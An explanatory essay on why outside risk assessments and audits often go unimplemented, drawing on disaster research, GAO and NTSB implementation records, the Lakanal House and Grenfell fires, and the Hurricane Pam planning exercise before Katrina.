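# Whether third-party risk assessments lead to action

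## What a third-party risk assessment is, and why its advice may go unused

A third-party risk assessment is an examination of a hazard, or of an organisation's practices, by people outside that organisation. For example, a county government asks geologists to map the unstable slopes above a town, an oil company asks a panel of engineers to look at its refineries, or the companies that train the most capable AI models let outside researchers test the models. The assessors report their findings (faults, gaps or dangers) and usually add recommendations. They rarely have the power to carry these out, so the follow-through (what happens to a recommendation after delivery) depends mostly on the people who receive the report.

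Some recipients do everything the assessors asked, some do half, and some do nothing. One popular explanation for inaction is that nobody owned the report, meaning that no named person or body had the job of acting on it and the authority and money to do so. That may well be right in many cases, but researchers who study disasters and organisations have described several other reasons advice goes unused. Most of them lead to the same visible result, so telling them apart requires looking at what kind of assessment it was and how far its advice got towards being carried out.

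### Kinds of assessment

A hazard study starts from a danger and assesses what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The danger can come from a river, a volcano or a technology without anyone having broken a rule, so it is often unclear who should act on the study's recommendations. If a valley floods once a century, that concerns the council that zones the land, the engineers who maintain the levees, the insurers and everyone who lives there.

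*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. The expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule for hiring tools, a US rule of thumb under which no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's. Writing the expectations down beforehand makes a finding hard to dispute, but only on the matters they cover. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, cites research on New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring systems. An auditor may be able to satisfy that law with an incomplete assessment of bias.

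The review of a company's own risk report is newer and is found mainly in frontier AI, the training of the most capable general-purpose models. The developer writes an argument about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work, and outsiders check it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify the company's claims about safety and security and also evaluate its systems and practices against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. When a reviewer finds a weak step in a risk report, the developer can respond by rewriting the passage, changing the practice, or both. Rewriting the passage helps outsiders judge the risk but does not reduce it.

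Investigators who arrive after an incident work backwards from a known harm. They have the public's attention, and nobody can dismiss the danger as hypothetical. Two standard examples are the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003.

Assessors also differ in who hired them. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", even one from an outside firm, and reserve "external" for those without one. An outside firm under contract gets access to staff and documents, but the organisation it examines usually chooses and pays it. Researchers tested the effects of this arrangement in an experiment in Gujarat. Journalists and academics without a contract answer to nobody at the company, but they struggle to get information. Birhane and colleagues note that they are also vulnerable to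 corporate retaliation and to attacks on their methods once they publish.

### From finding to fix

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into stages: discovering the harm to look for, identifying the standard, analysing performance, and communicating the results to people who might use them. Their list stops at about the point where follow-through begins. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* follows earlier scholars in treating an audit as part of a wider process that continues after the analysis, in which the audited body faces consequences or has to act. After the results are communicated, the process runs roughly as follows.

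1. Delivery: the assessors hand the report to someone, who may or may not be in a position to do anything about it.
2. Reply: the recipient answers, ideally in an implementation report, a written statement of what it will do about each recommendation and why not where it refuses.
3. Acceptance: the recipient commits itself to a recommendation, in whole or in part.
4. Owner and deadline: a named person or body gets the job, the authority, the budget and a date.
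5. Action: the owner does the work.
6. Verification: somebody other than the owner checks that the action happened and that it worked.

NASA's safety office went through most of these steps and still did not turn out as recommended. The Challenger commission recommended an independent headquarters office for safety, with its own funding and direct authority over every safety body in the agency. According to *System Effects*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, NASA accepted the recommendation and set up the office. But each NASA centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and was funded by the activities it oversaw. Seventeen years after Challenger, the investigators of the Columbia accident established that the recommendation had not been carried out, although anyone checking only whether the office existed would have marked it as done.

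The rate of follow-through depends on which step is counted. In an invented example, assessors give a chemical company 20 recommendations and the company accepts 16. A year later its managers report that 12 are done, and an outside inspector confirms 8. Follow-through is 80% if one counts acceptances, 60% by the managers' report and 40% by the inspector's. Dividing the 12 by the 16 accepted recommendations, rather than by all 20, would raise the managers' figure to 75%. The four actions reported but not confirmed may have been done, since the inspector may not have checked them yet. So 40% is roughly the minimum, and 60% is the maximum if all completed work has been reported. A reader cannot tell from these percentages whether the four rejected recommendations concerned minor matters such as signposts or serious ones such as pressure valves.

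In AI, most of the effort so far has gone into the stages before an assessment is delivered. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) surveyed audit tools and interviewed the people who use them. It found plenty of tools for evaluating systems, but these often fell short of helping auditors achieve accountability in practice. Brundage and colleagues are thorough about how an audit should run. Their eight design principles, as set out in the executive summary, cover scope, access, independence, rigour, continuous monitoring and more, and they want the full report to go to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. None of the eight specifies who must act on a recommendation or by when.

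### Why a report may go nowhere

Birhane and colleagues looked at 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, and at audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, civil society and consultancies. They concluded that only a subset of AI audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and called such impact "fairly uncommon". This finding alone doesn't explain why the other audits did not lead to that accountability, and there are at least seven possible explanations.

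The first explanation people usually give is that nobody was responsible for acting on the advice, but less has been written about this than one might expect. The nearest thing to a classic statement comes from the sociologist Barry Turner. Tombs (1990), writing on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, quotes him as saying that disasters arise when the relevant information does not reach those with the power to act on it, at the right time and in a form they can use. Turner's point is about information that fails to arrive, which differs somewhat from a report that arrives but that nobody has the job of acting on. The NASA safety office is a closer fit, since it had a head and a title but lacked authority and money. Evidence against the explanation would be recommendations that lapsed although a named owner had a budget and a deadline, or recommendations that somebody carried out although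 no one was ever assigned to them. Challenger itself is an awkward case. Everyone at the agency knew about the fault in the booster rockets' seals, according to Vaughan, and NASA held a formal review before each launch whose members could have stopped the flights but judged the risk acceptable.

Responsibility may instead be split among too many bodies. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, at least five contingency plans for an oil spill already existed, from the national government, the Coast Guard, a regional body, the state and Alyeska, the oil companies' joint pipeline operator. Clarke (1989) spent ten days in Alaska that July interviewing those involved, and reports in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* that one official compared the situation to a pilot with a failed engine radioing the airline's chief executive for instructions. If split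 jurisdiction is the problem, advice that falls within one body's remit should be acted on more often than advice that needs three bodies to agree. Clarke doubted that quicker decisions would have saved much in this case, because responders had 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant on hand and needed nearly 500,000.

Advice may also go unused because a fix costs money this year, while the harm it would prevent may never come. Clarke notes that in Alaska realistic planning was expensive and part of Alyeska's business was to keep costs down, though he did not think this was the whole explanation. In *Natural Hazards and Public Management*, a collection of case studies of floods and wildfires, Seibel, Butt and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence of risk does not decide policy on its own, because officials also have to house a growing population, keep housing markets going and pay for infrastructure.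 On this view, officials may understand a hazard study and still not act on it. Cost would be a weaker explanation if cheap recommendations went unused about as often as expensive ones. Vaughan's account of NASA suggests that doubt about the danger matters too. Managers always stopped flying to repair a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. They would not delay the schedule to thoroughly analyze ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed able to withstand, because they were not sure the danger justified it.

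An organization may also commission an assessment just to have commissioned one. *Information in organizations as signal and symbol* (Feldman and March, 1981) is the founding text for this idea. According to a summary on the management blog Eight to Late (2012), it describes decision makers who spend considerable time and effort gathering information, then ignore it when they choose. They gather it because doing so signifies competence, which is measured by the volume of information. On this account, a manager can commission a study in good faith, because that is what responsible managers do, and never connect it to a decision.

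In a later book, *Mission Improbable*, Clarke developed the related idea of "fantasy documents", plans that have no chance of success but serve organisations and the public as symbols of control. One example is Alyeska's plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels (the Exxon Valdez lost 260,000), which assumed low waves, a light wind, good visibility and flawless coordination among all the agencies. State regulators had insisted on including a large spill, over Alyeska's strong objections, and all the parties then approved the result. Clarke was describing organisations' own plans, so applying the idea to advice from outsiders extends it. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends it to the "lessons learned" reports that follow disasters, which he thinks officials often produce to prove that somebody in authority has "done something". In AI the corresponding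 charge is "audit-washing", which *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), drawing on Birhane and colleagues, describes as powerful interests using audits to create an impression of accountability without the substance.

There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Reviewing Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) noted that it is inconsistent about whether fantasy documents do nothing or make things worse, and that Clarke himself reviews disasters in which realistic planning had eased the consequences. He also stressed that, in Clarke's account, these documents come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts and protest groups rather than from a single cynical author. The charge is also too easy to make, since any unused report will look like a show to someone who already distrusts the client. A fair test would look for behaviour that display explains poorly, such as commissioning a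 study in confidence or paying for repairs that no outsider will see.

Organisations can also come to overlook warnings without anybody deciding to ignore them. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, studied the public inquiries into three disasters and found that each had a long "incubation" stage in which events at odds with accepted beliefs piled up unnoticed. Common features included rigid institutional beliefs, a tendency to minimise danger as it emerged and the neglect of complaints from outsiders. Vaughan's account of NASA describes in more detail a similar process, which she calls the normalisation of deviance. Each safe return strengthened the belief that a flaw was tolerable. Damage on one flight followed by little or none on the next was a mixed signal, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Damage from unprecedented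 circumstances was a weak signal, since no one expected the circumstances to recur. When damage turned up on flight after flight, engineers came to see it as a sign that the machine was behaving as usual.

It isn't obvious how much of this carries over to a formal assessment. A bound report with numbered recommendations is not a weak signal mixed in with good news; someone has to do something with it, if only file it. Routine probably matters more at the two ends. Before the report, it limits what assessors get to see: NASA had an external safety panel with real independence, but the panel inspected at infrequent intervals, and unless the engineers had classed a problem as serious it did not come to the attention of safety staff. After the report, routine wears the changes away. NASA hired more safety personnel after Challenger and then, when budgets tightened in the following years, cut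 them again and passed more of the work to contractors. The explanation fits badly where managers discussed a recommendation as something out of the ordinary, minuted the discussion and turned it down. (Vaughan worked on the staff of the Columbia investigation, and the investigators used her earlier research on Challenger, so their agreement with her is not independent confirmation.)

Clients can also leave a recommendation undecided by commissioning another study. People often complain of this, but it is poorly documented. The nearest case in Vaughan's material again comes from NASA, after Columbia. The investigators told the agency's leaders to change its culture but gave no clear guidance on how. In December 2003 NASA invited contractors to bid for a cultural analysis, and the winner ran a survey to which 40% of staff responded. Vaughan thought the contractor had reduced the investigators'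 account of budgets, schedules and power to a problem of communication and decision-making. But NASA was also building the independent technical authority the investigators had asked for, so the survey did not replace action on all their recommendations. Some further inquiry was also sensible, because "change your culture" is such a vague instruction. There is more reason to suspect delay when a second study covers questions the first has already answered, and less when the client says in advance which decision the study will settle, and by what date, and then makes that decision.

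Finally, the advice may have been poor and the recipient right to refuse it, a possibility that writers on ignored warnings tend to overlook. Assessors without access can misread the situation, and even investigators with good access can focus on the wrong causes. In Vaughan's judgement, the Challenger commission left NASA's budget-setters in the White House and Congress out of its account of the causes, so the agency could follow much of its advice and still return to its old habits. After Columbia, many at NASA thought that the finding of an agency-wide cultural failure wrongly blamed parts of the agency that worked well. Telling a reasoned refusal from an excuse requires reasons written down at the time, which an implementation report provides. This explanation is less likely if the recipient gave no reasons, or if managers objected only after someone asked why nothing had happened. But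 a reason that looks sound can also be wrong. Engineers warned about the low temperatures before the Challenger launch, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers that it was unsafe to fly.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same recommendation, and three or four fit the NASA safety office. Knowing the step at which a recommendation stopped helps narrow down the explanations. If the recipient never replied, perhaps replying was nobody's job, or commissioning the assessment had already served its purpose. A written refusal suggests that the recipient objected to the cost of following the advice or to its quality, and outsiders can examine the reasons. If the recipient accepted and assigned a recommendation but then let it lapse, the cause was more probably organizational routine,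 or that the person assigned to it had no budget.

### Looking back from disasters

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people who began with a catastrophe, searched its history for warnings, and usually found some. Choo's *Organizational Disasters* (2008) observes that warning signals become "painfully clear in hindsight". *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010), from an LSE risk journal, says people are likely to assign blame in retrospect whenever warnings seem to have gone unheeded. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, quotes his advice not to judge decision makers too harshly with the benefit of hindsight.

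The choice of cases to study is a separate problem from hindsight, and arguably a worse one, because judging the people involved fairly does not correct it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that assessors issue 1,000 warnings, and that 100 of them are right, meaning a disaster will follow unless someone acts. Recipients cannot tell which warnings are right, so they heed 90% of both the right ones and the false alarms, and acting always works. Ninety disasters are then prevented and ten happen. A researcher who studies those ten will find an ignored warning behind each and may conclude that organisations usually ignore warnings, when in fact they ignored one in ten. She may also conclude that ignored warnings are generally right. But 90 of the 100 ignored warnings were false alarms, which her study leaves out because no disaster followed them.

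The sociologist Charles Perrow made this point about accident investigations in a passage quoted in the same retrospective. He said that investigators examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. The better researchers in this literature admit the problem. Seibel and colleagues write that they chose "exemplary cases of undeniable failure" and that the availability of primary sources biased the selection. *Institutions and disaster outcomes*, a 2012 review from the UK Government Office for Science, reduces the problem by comparing nine earthquakes, cyclones and floods and looking for institutional successes as well as weaknesses. But all nine were disasters, included only if data on their impacts had been published, and the researchers warned that they could not determine unambiguously whether institutions had caused the outcomes. Vaughan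 concedes something similar about NASA, where any accidents prevented by the changes after Challenger in 1986 tend to be overlooked because of the Columbia accident in 2003.

Researchers can avoid much of this by tracking every recommendation from the day it is delivered. Official bodies that publish implementation rates do a version of it. Case histories are still the best way to see how a piece of advice got lost, and they are most trustworthy when they rest on what people wrote before they knew the outcome. For example, in 1987, two years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, Alyeska's planners wrote that a spill of 200,000 barrels was "highly unlikely" and devoted about two of their plan's 248 pages to the response to one.

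## How often official recommendations are carried out

Two American agencies have tracked for decades how often their recommendations are carried out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal departments for Congress, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents. Neither can order anyone to act, but both report that recipients eventually carry out roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of their recommendations. That is a much higher share than histories of disasters suggest. Britain has kept no such count for recommendations from its public inquiries or coroners.

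### How GAO keeps count

GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in the year to September 2025. Each one goes into a public database, and GAO's staff update its status at least once a year. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes how they check that status. They may interview the agency's officials, ask for documents, search its databases or consult its inspector general (the agency's in-house watchdog). They have to verify what the agency reports, and a senior executive and a separate quality-assurance office review every item before GAO counts it as implemented. An agency that has done half of what GAO asked gets no credit. GAO's count therefore corresponds to the inspector's count in the invented example of the chemical company, not the managers'.

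Until 2024, GAO's main measure was the share of recommendations made four years earlier that agencies had implemented. That share was between 75% and 77% from fiscal 2020 to 2023 and fell to 70% in 2024. GAO reported 77% for fiscal 2025 against a target of 80%, and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* keeps the target at 80% for the next two years.

In 2025, GAO began measuring the share of recommendations carried out after five years instead of four. The rates for 2024 and 2025 therefore both cover recommendations from fiscal 2020, of which agencies had carried out 70% after four years and 77% after five. The increase is not evidence of a recovery or of agencies becoming quicker. Checking for one would require the four-year rate for fiscal 2021 recommendations, but GAO's yearly table gives only the five-year rate for 2025.

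GAO says it made the change because agencies keep working on recommendations in the fifth year, which has historically added about four percentage points. It also thinks fixes take longer now because the problems have become more complex and more often involve several agencies. This fits the idea that split responsibility delays fixes, but it is also GAO's own explanation for missing a target.

GAO calculates some of its other figures differently. Since 2011 it has reported every year on federal programmes that overlap or duplicate one another. By March 2026, Congress and the agencies had fully or partly addressed 1,662 of the 2,148 actions it proposed, which is again 77%. Without the 124 partly addressed actions, the figure is 72%. GAO also reports that agencies have implemented about 84% of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations it has made since 2010. This figure has no fixed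 follow-up period, so agencies have had up to 15 years to implement the oldest recommendations.

GAO is judging its own success, which gives it some reason to be generous. But its rule against partial credit lowers the yearly headline rate, which stayed below 80% in every year from fiscal 2020 to 2025. If GAO were determined to make itself look good, it would probably have reported a higher rate. A bigger worry is that the percentage gives every recommendation the same weight, whether it concerns a telephone line or a nuclear waste site.

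### Whether the easy items dominate

GAO keeps a separate list of priority recommendations, which are those not yet implemented that it thinks deserve the attention of the agency's head. Acting on them might, for example, save a lot of money, stop fraud or bring a programme within the law. In fiscal 2025 GAO sent 31 letters about them to heads of departments and agencies, and for the first time it also wrote to some chief financial and information officers. If agencies carry out the easy recommendations first, they should implement the priority ones more slowly than the rest.

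Third-party risk assessments do seem to lead to action. Figures for five agencies come from the homeland-security news site HSToday, OrangeSlices AI's *GAO Priority Open Recommendations*, and notices from the policy news site Legis1 on the General Services Administration, the Department of Education and NASA. The figures for each agency cover about a year, ending in 2025 for the Treasury and in 2026 for the others.

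| Agency | Priority items at the start | Implemented | On the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 39 | 5 | 39 |
| Treasury | 34 | 4 | 32 |
| General Services Administration | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Education | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| NASA | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Together the five agencies implemented 13 of 93 items, or 14%. At that pace they would implement about 53% in five years, compared with 77% for GAO's recommendations in general. The comparison is rough because these five agencies may not be typical, and because GAO's priority list includes only recommendations not yet implemented, so it omits important advice that agencies took at once. GAO also removed two items from the Homeland Security list because they were no longer valid and two from the Treasury list because they no longer warranted priority. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that agencies implement less than 77% of the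 recommendations GAO considers most important.

Even recommendations that seem easy to carry out can be delayed. In September 2020 GAO reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide to its public assistance grants left out where and how to report suspected fraud, and recommended adding this information. The agency published the updated guide in January 2025, more than four years later, which was too late for the old deadline but within the new one.

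Advice that is acted on late can still be useful. In January 2008 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring a tighter review of Medicaid demonstrations, in which states try out changes to the public health programme for people on low incomes. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) counts the matter as fully addressed by a law of July 2025, more than 17 years later. A check after five or even fifteen years would have recorded the advice as ignored. The law requires the programme's chief actuary to certify that such projects will not add to federal spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that this could save about $3 billion over ten years.

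### Influence or modest advice

A high implementation rate could mean that agencies listen to GAO, or that GAO recommends changes that are easy or that agencies were going to make anyway. When GAO claims a benefit, such as money saved, its staff must document a cause-and-effect link between GAO's work and the result. The definition of the implementation rate includes no such requirement, so a change the agency had already planned counts the same as one GAO persuaded it to make.

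The average recommendation is a poor guide to the value of GAO's work because the benefits are concentrated in a few. GAO credits its work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits in fiscal 2025 and attributes just over half of that to two pieces of advice. Better fraud controls on pandemic loans to small businesses accounted for $16.6 billion, and the use of recent cost data in estimates for Medicaid demonstrations accounted for $15.7 billion. An agency could implement 95% of GAO's recommendations and do very little good if the other 5% were the ones that mattered.

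GAO also tries to make only recommendations that are specific, feasible and cost-effective, and to address them to somebody with the authority to act. This is sensible, but it makes the 77% hard to apply to other kinds of assessment. A hazard study for a valley with six landowners and three councils may have no obvious recipient for its most important advice. GAO would either find one or leave the recommendation out, and recommendations it leaves out aren't counted when the rate is calculated.

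The same filter makes GAO's record an interesting test of the claim that reports lapse because nobody owns them. Nearly all these recommendations went to someone with the authority to act, were followed up yearly and were listed publicly, yet agencies had not fully carried out 23% of them after five years. So naming the right recipient isn't enough. An owner would also have a budget and a deadline, and GAO sometimes finds that the agency has not appointed one. In October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO asked Congress to consider directing the Pentagon to act on two earlier recommendations that were still open. One was to define which organisations handle which duties in AI collaboration. The other, which may have stayed open because it had no owner, was to assign an owner and a timeline for identifying the department's AI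 workforce.

An adviser judged by how often its recommendations are carried out has an incentive to ask for less. There is no sign that GAO has acted on this incentive, but the number of its recommendations is worth watching. GAO made 1,173 new recommendations in fiscal 2026, down 36% from the year before, although it published almost as many products (663 against 671). Any effect on the implementation rate will not be visible until 2031.

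### The transport safety board's labels

The National Transportation Safety Board grades the replies it gets as well as the outcome. Each recommendation has a two-part status. The first part is "open" if the board is still waiting for something and "closed" if it has stopped waiting. The second part gives the board's opinion of the recipient's conduct. The four main labels work as follows.

- Open, acceptable response: the recipient has a plan that would satisfy the board but has not finished.
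- Open, unacceptable response: the recipient has refused or is moving too slowly, and the board still hopes to change its mind.
- Closed, acceptable action: the recipient did what the board asked.
- Closed, unacceptable action: the recipient did not, and the board has given up.

Other labels cover alternative fixes that serve the same purpose, and advice overtaken by events or a newer recommendation. The label "reconsidered" applies when the recipient objected and the board came to agree, or when the recipient was already doing the right thing. GAO's percentage doesn't separate agencies that ignored good advice from agencies that were right to reject bad advice.

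US law also requires the secretary of transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation received from the board. The reply must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for whatever it accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. This is effectively an implementation report, and the European Union has since put a comparable duty on large online platforms that receive an audit. But the 90-day requirement applies only to the secretary. Many of the board's recommendations go to airlines, railways, manufacturers and states, which are not required to reply.

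For years the board has reported an acceptance rate of a little over 80%. The same cautions apply as with GAO, since the board decides what is acceptable and counts each recommendation once. The rate also depends on whether it covers all recommendations or only closed ones. A rate based on closed recommendations leaves out those that stay open longest, which are often the ones recipients have resisted most.

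The board's 80% average includes recommendations that met strong resistance, such as those in its long campaign for automatic train control. In August 1969, two passenger trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year, the board asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study the feasibility of a system that would control trains automatically where passenger trains have to pass others. It repeated the request in stronger terms after later crashes, and in 1990 it put what became known as positive train control on its first list of most wanted improvements. The technology stops or slows a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast.

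The regulator studied the idea more than once and objected to the cost, which it estimated at about twenty times the safety benefits when it finally wrote the rule. Congress overruled that objection in October 2008, a month after a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The law set a deadline of 2015, which Congress later extended, and railways did not have the system running on all the required lines until the end of 2020, half a century after the first request. By the board's count, the system would have prevented more than 150 accidents during that time, which killed over 300 people.

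Cost explains far more of the delay than the idea that advice lapses because nobody is responsible for it. The board knew whom to ask, the regulator had to reply, and both sides kept track of the matter for decades. The death toll alone doesn't settle whether the regulator was wrong, because the same money might have saved more lives elsewhere, for example at level crossings. But the estimate of twenty to one may have been too pessimistic, since it included safety benefits and not gains in efficiency.

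### Britain's missing record

After a disaster, British ministers often set up a public inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005. The chair can compel witnesses to give evidence, but the Act does not require the government to respond to the recommendations. The inquiry ends once the chair delivers the final report, and the team that knows the subject best and has the most reason to follow up disbands. GAO and the transport safety board are permanent, so they can keep checking what happened to their recommendations.

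In *How public inquiries can lead to change*, a study for the Institute for Government, Norris and Shepheard (2017) looked at the 68 inquiries that had taken place since 1990 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six. A House of Lords committee on statutory inquiries reached a similar conclusion in *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust* (2024). It found that governments had failed to implement recommendations, including ones they had accepted, and that nobody was monitoring them properly. It proposed that a permanent joint committee of both Houses of Parliament do so. Neither study gives a British rate to compare with GAO's 77%, because Britain doesn't track the recommendations. The worst cases come to light, usually after another disaster, but most successes don't, so we can't say whether British inquiries do better or worse than GAO.

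The Grenfell Tower inquiry, which published its final report in the same month as the Lords committee, went further. It recommended that the law require the government to keep a public record of recommendations by inquiries, coroners and select committees, with the steps taken in response and the reasons for any refusal. In February 2025 the government agreed to publish a record on its website of recommendations made by public inquiries since 2024, but postponed deciding whether to make this a legal duty. Such a record would be useful, but it would not have included the recommendations that mattered most to Grenfell, because a coroner made them in 2013.

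### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

On 3 July 2009 a fire killed three women and three children in Lakanal House, a 14-storey council block in Camberwell, south London. It began when a television caught fire in a ninth-floor flat. Panels that the council had fitted beneath the windows during a refurbishment a few years earlier burned through in minutes, and the flames spread to flats above. Emergency operators told residents who rang for help to stay where they were. This was the normal "stay put" advice for such blocks, which assumes that a fire will remain in the flat where it started.

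Frances Kirkham, the coroner at the inquests, wrote to the communities secretary, Eric Pickles, on 28 March 2013. She asked his department to do four main things.

- Publish national guidance on the "stay put" principle and how it fits with advice to get out.
- Clarify what a fire risk assessment should cover, including whether assessors should look inside flats.
- Encourage landlords of high-rise blocks to consider fitting sprinklers.
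- Review Approved Document B, the official guidance on how to meet the fire-safety part of the building regulations. She wanted it to be clear about the spread of fire over external walls and intelligible to the many kinds of people who build and refurbish flats.

Pickles replied on 20 May, within the 56 days the rules allowed. He responded on "stay put" by referring to a guide that local government had published in 2011. His department had written to social landlords to pass on the coroner's recommendation on sprinklers. He promised a formal review of Approved Document B, with research first and a new edition in 2016/17.

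The promise to review Approved Document B might well have been rated "open, acceptable response" in 2013 if the coroner had used the transport safety board's labels, because it had an accountable department, a plan and a rough date. But a coroner can ask for a reply and has no power to check what follows, so there was nobody to change the label later. An all-party parliamentary group on fire safety wrote to ministers repeatedly, and in 2014 pressed them not to wait another three years. The minister, Stephen Williams, replied that he had seen nothing to suggest the changes were urgent. In October 2016 his successor, Gavin Barwell, told the House of Commons that the department was still committed to the review.

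On 14 June 2017 a fire started in a fridge-freezer on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London. It spread to the new cladding, which contained a plastic that burns fiercely, and reached the top of the building in under half an hour. The fire brigade kept to the "stay put" advice for almost two hours. Seventy-two people died. The flats had no sprinklers, and the department had not published the new edition of Approved Document B.

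In its 2024 final report, the inquiry strongly criticised the department for responding to the coroner without any sense of urgency. It concluded that the government's drive to cut regulation had so dominated the department that officials delayed or disregarded even matters of life and death. Pickles told the inquiry that the drive had not applied to the building regulations, but the inquiry rejected his evidence because the documents contradicted it. It also found that the department had left day-to-day responsibility for this part of the regulations to one relatively junior official, with too little supervision. The recommendation therefore had an owner in a sense, but he was too junior to push it past ministers who had other priorities. His lack of seniority and the political pressure to cut regulation both seem to have mattered, but their effects are hard to separate because a more senior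 official would have faced the same pressure.

Carrying out the coroner's advice might not have prevented the fire. Contractors finished the refurbishment of Grenfell in 2016, so the new edition the department had promised for 2016/17 would have come too late to affect the cladding. A quicker review might have helped by making clear to the designers that such materials were unsafe on a tall building. But the inquiry found that the cladding had also broken the existing regulations, and some of the companies involved knew more about its dangers than they disclosed. There is a stronger case that better guidance on "stay put" would have made a difference. Clear national instructions on when to abandon it would not have stopped the fire, but more people might have left while the stairs were still passable. A revised edition of Approved Document B came out in 2019, six years after the coroner's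 letter.

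## Hurricane Pam, Oso and Mount Maunganui: hazard studies before three disasters

Hazard studies often have no obvious recipient, whereas the coroner at the Lakanal House inquests knew which minister to write to. There was no obvious recipient before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, or before a hillside buried a neighbourhood near Oso, in Washington state, in March 2014. The recipient was clearer at Mount Maunganui in New Zealand, where six people died in January 2026 on a campsite that the city council owned and ran. In all three cases, experts had put their warnings in writing before the disaster, so it is possible to see roughly where the advice stopped.

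### Hurricane Pam

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges was heading for Louisiana but veered away at the last moment. Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, so if a storm surge came over the levees, they would trap the water inside the city. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate inquiry's report on Katrina, describes how the near miss led Louisiana's emergency planners to seek a plan for the worst case. In August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for one, but FEMA did not respond.

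FEMA's next director, Joe Allbaugh, visited the city in spring 2001 and was surprised to learn that no federal plan existed. That October the agency paid a contractor, URS, $97,000 to gather information. The project then stopped and started for a year because of budget problems, the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security work, and disagreements between FEMA and the state over what the project should cover. Money to write the plan arrived only in March 2004, and the state had to spend it by the end of September.

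Planners normally write a plan first and then test it with an exercise. Louisiana's planners had too little time for that, so they designed an exercise during which officials would write the plan. FEMA thought the first proposal was too expensive, and the planners dropped six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told Senate investigators that other studies and plans already covered evacuation, but that there had been very little planning for the period after landfall.

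In May 2004 FEMA hired Innovative Emergency Management (IEM), a disaster consultancy, to build the Hurricane Pam scenario and run the workshops. IEM's chief executive told the Senate that the first workshop began 53 days later (Beriwal, 2006, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*). More than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies and 13 parishes (Louisiana's equivalent of counties) came to Baton Rouge for eight days in July. Pam was not quite a third-party assessment, because outsiders described the hazard but the people who would have to respond wrote most of the recommendations. Bringing the right people together was still not enough to secure follow-through.

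IEM imagined a strong, slow-moving Category 3 hurricane, the middle of the five categories for wind speed. A slow storm builds up a higher surge. Beriwal compared the scenario with what was known about Katrina by January 2006, and many of the figures are close.

| | Hurricane Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Depth of flooding in New Orleans | 10–20 feet | up to 20 feet in some areas |
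| In public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | about 60,000 |
| Displaced | 1.1 million in Louisiana | 1 million on the Gulf Coast |
| Without electricity in Louisiana | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Buildings lost | 233,986 | 250,000 homes |
| Evacuated before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths | 61,290 | about 1,100 in Louisiana, with over 3,000 people missing |

The last two rows differ most. The Senate chapter gives Pam's death toll as 67,000. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) puts Katrina's at 1,833 across all the states it hit. Beriwal thought the evacuation explained the lower death toll, and it must explain part of it. In the scenario 64% of people stayed, compared with 10% to 20% in Katrina. But at Pam's death rate, Katrina would still have killed roughly 10,000 to 19,000 people. So either IEM overestimated how deadly such a flood would be,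 or Katrina, which moved faster, was less dangerous than the imaginary storm.

It isn't clear that Pam contributed much to the evacuation either. Beriwal attributed much of it to accurate forecasts and media coverage, though she was sure officials also had Pam's death toll in mind. The planners had dropped evacuation before landfall, along with other topics, to save money.

IEM turned the workshop notes into a 120-page draft plan by 6 August 2004, and Louisiana asked FEMA to fund more sessions to finish it. A session planned for September was delayed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel, about 1% of the $1.5 million it had committed to the exercise by August 2005. Beriwal lists a smaller workshop at the end of November, on housing, shelter and medical care.

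Money became easier to get after the Indian Ocean tsunami in December 2004, according to FEMA's former head of response. He had told the agency's director, Michael Brown, that a large hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people than the tsunami. Even so, the workshop on transport did not happen until late July 2005, and another on medical care ended five days before Katrina made landfall. Officials never got to several other topics, including security, communications and who would be in command.

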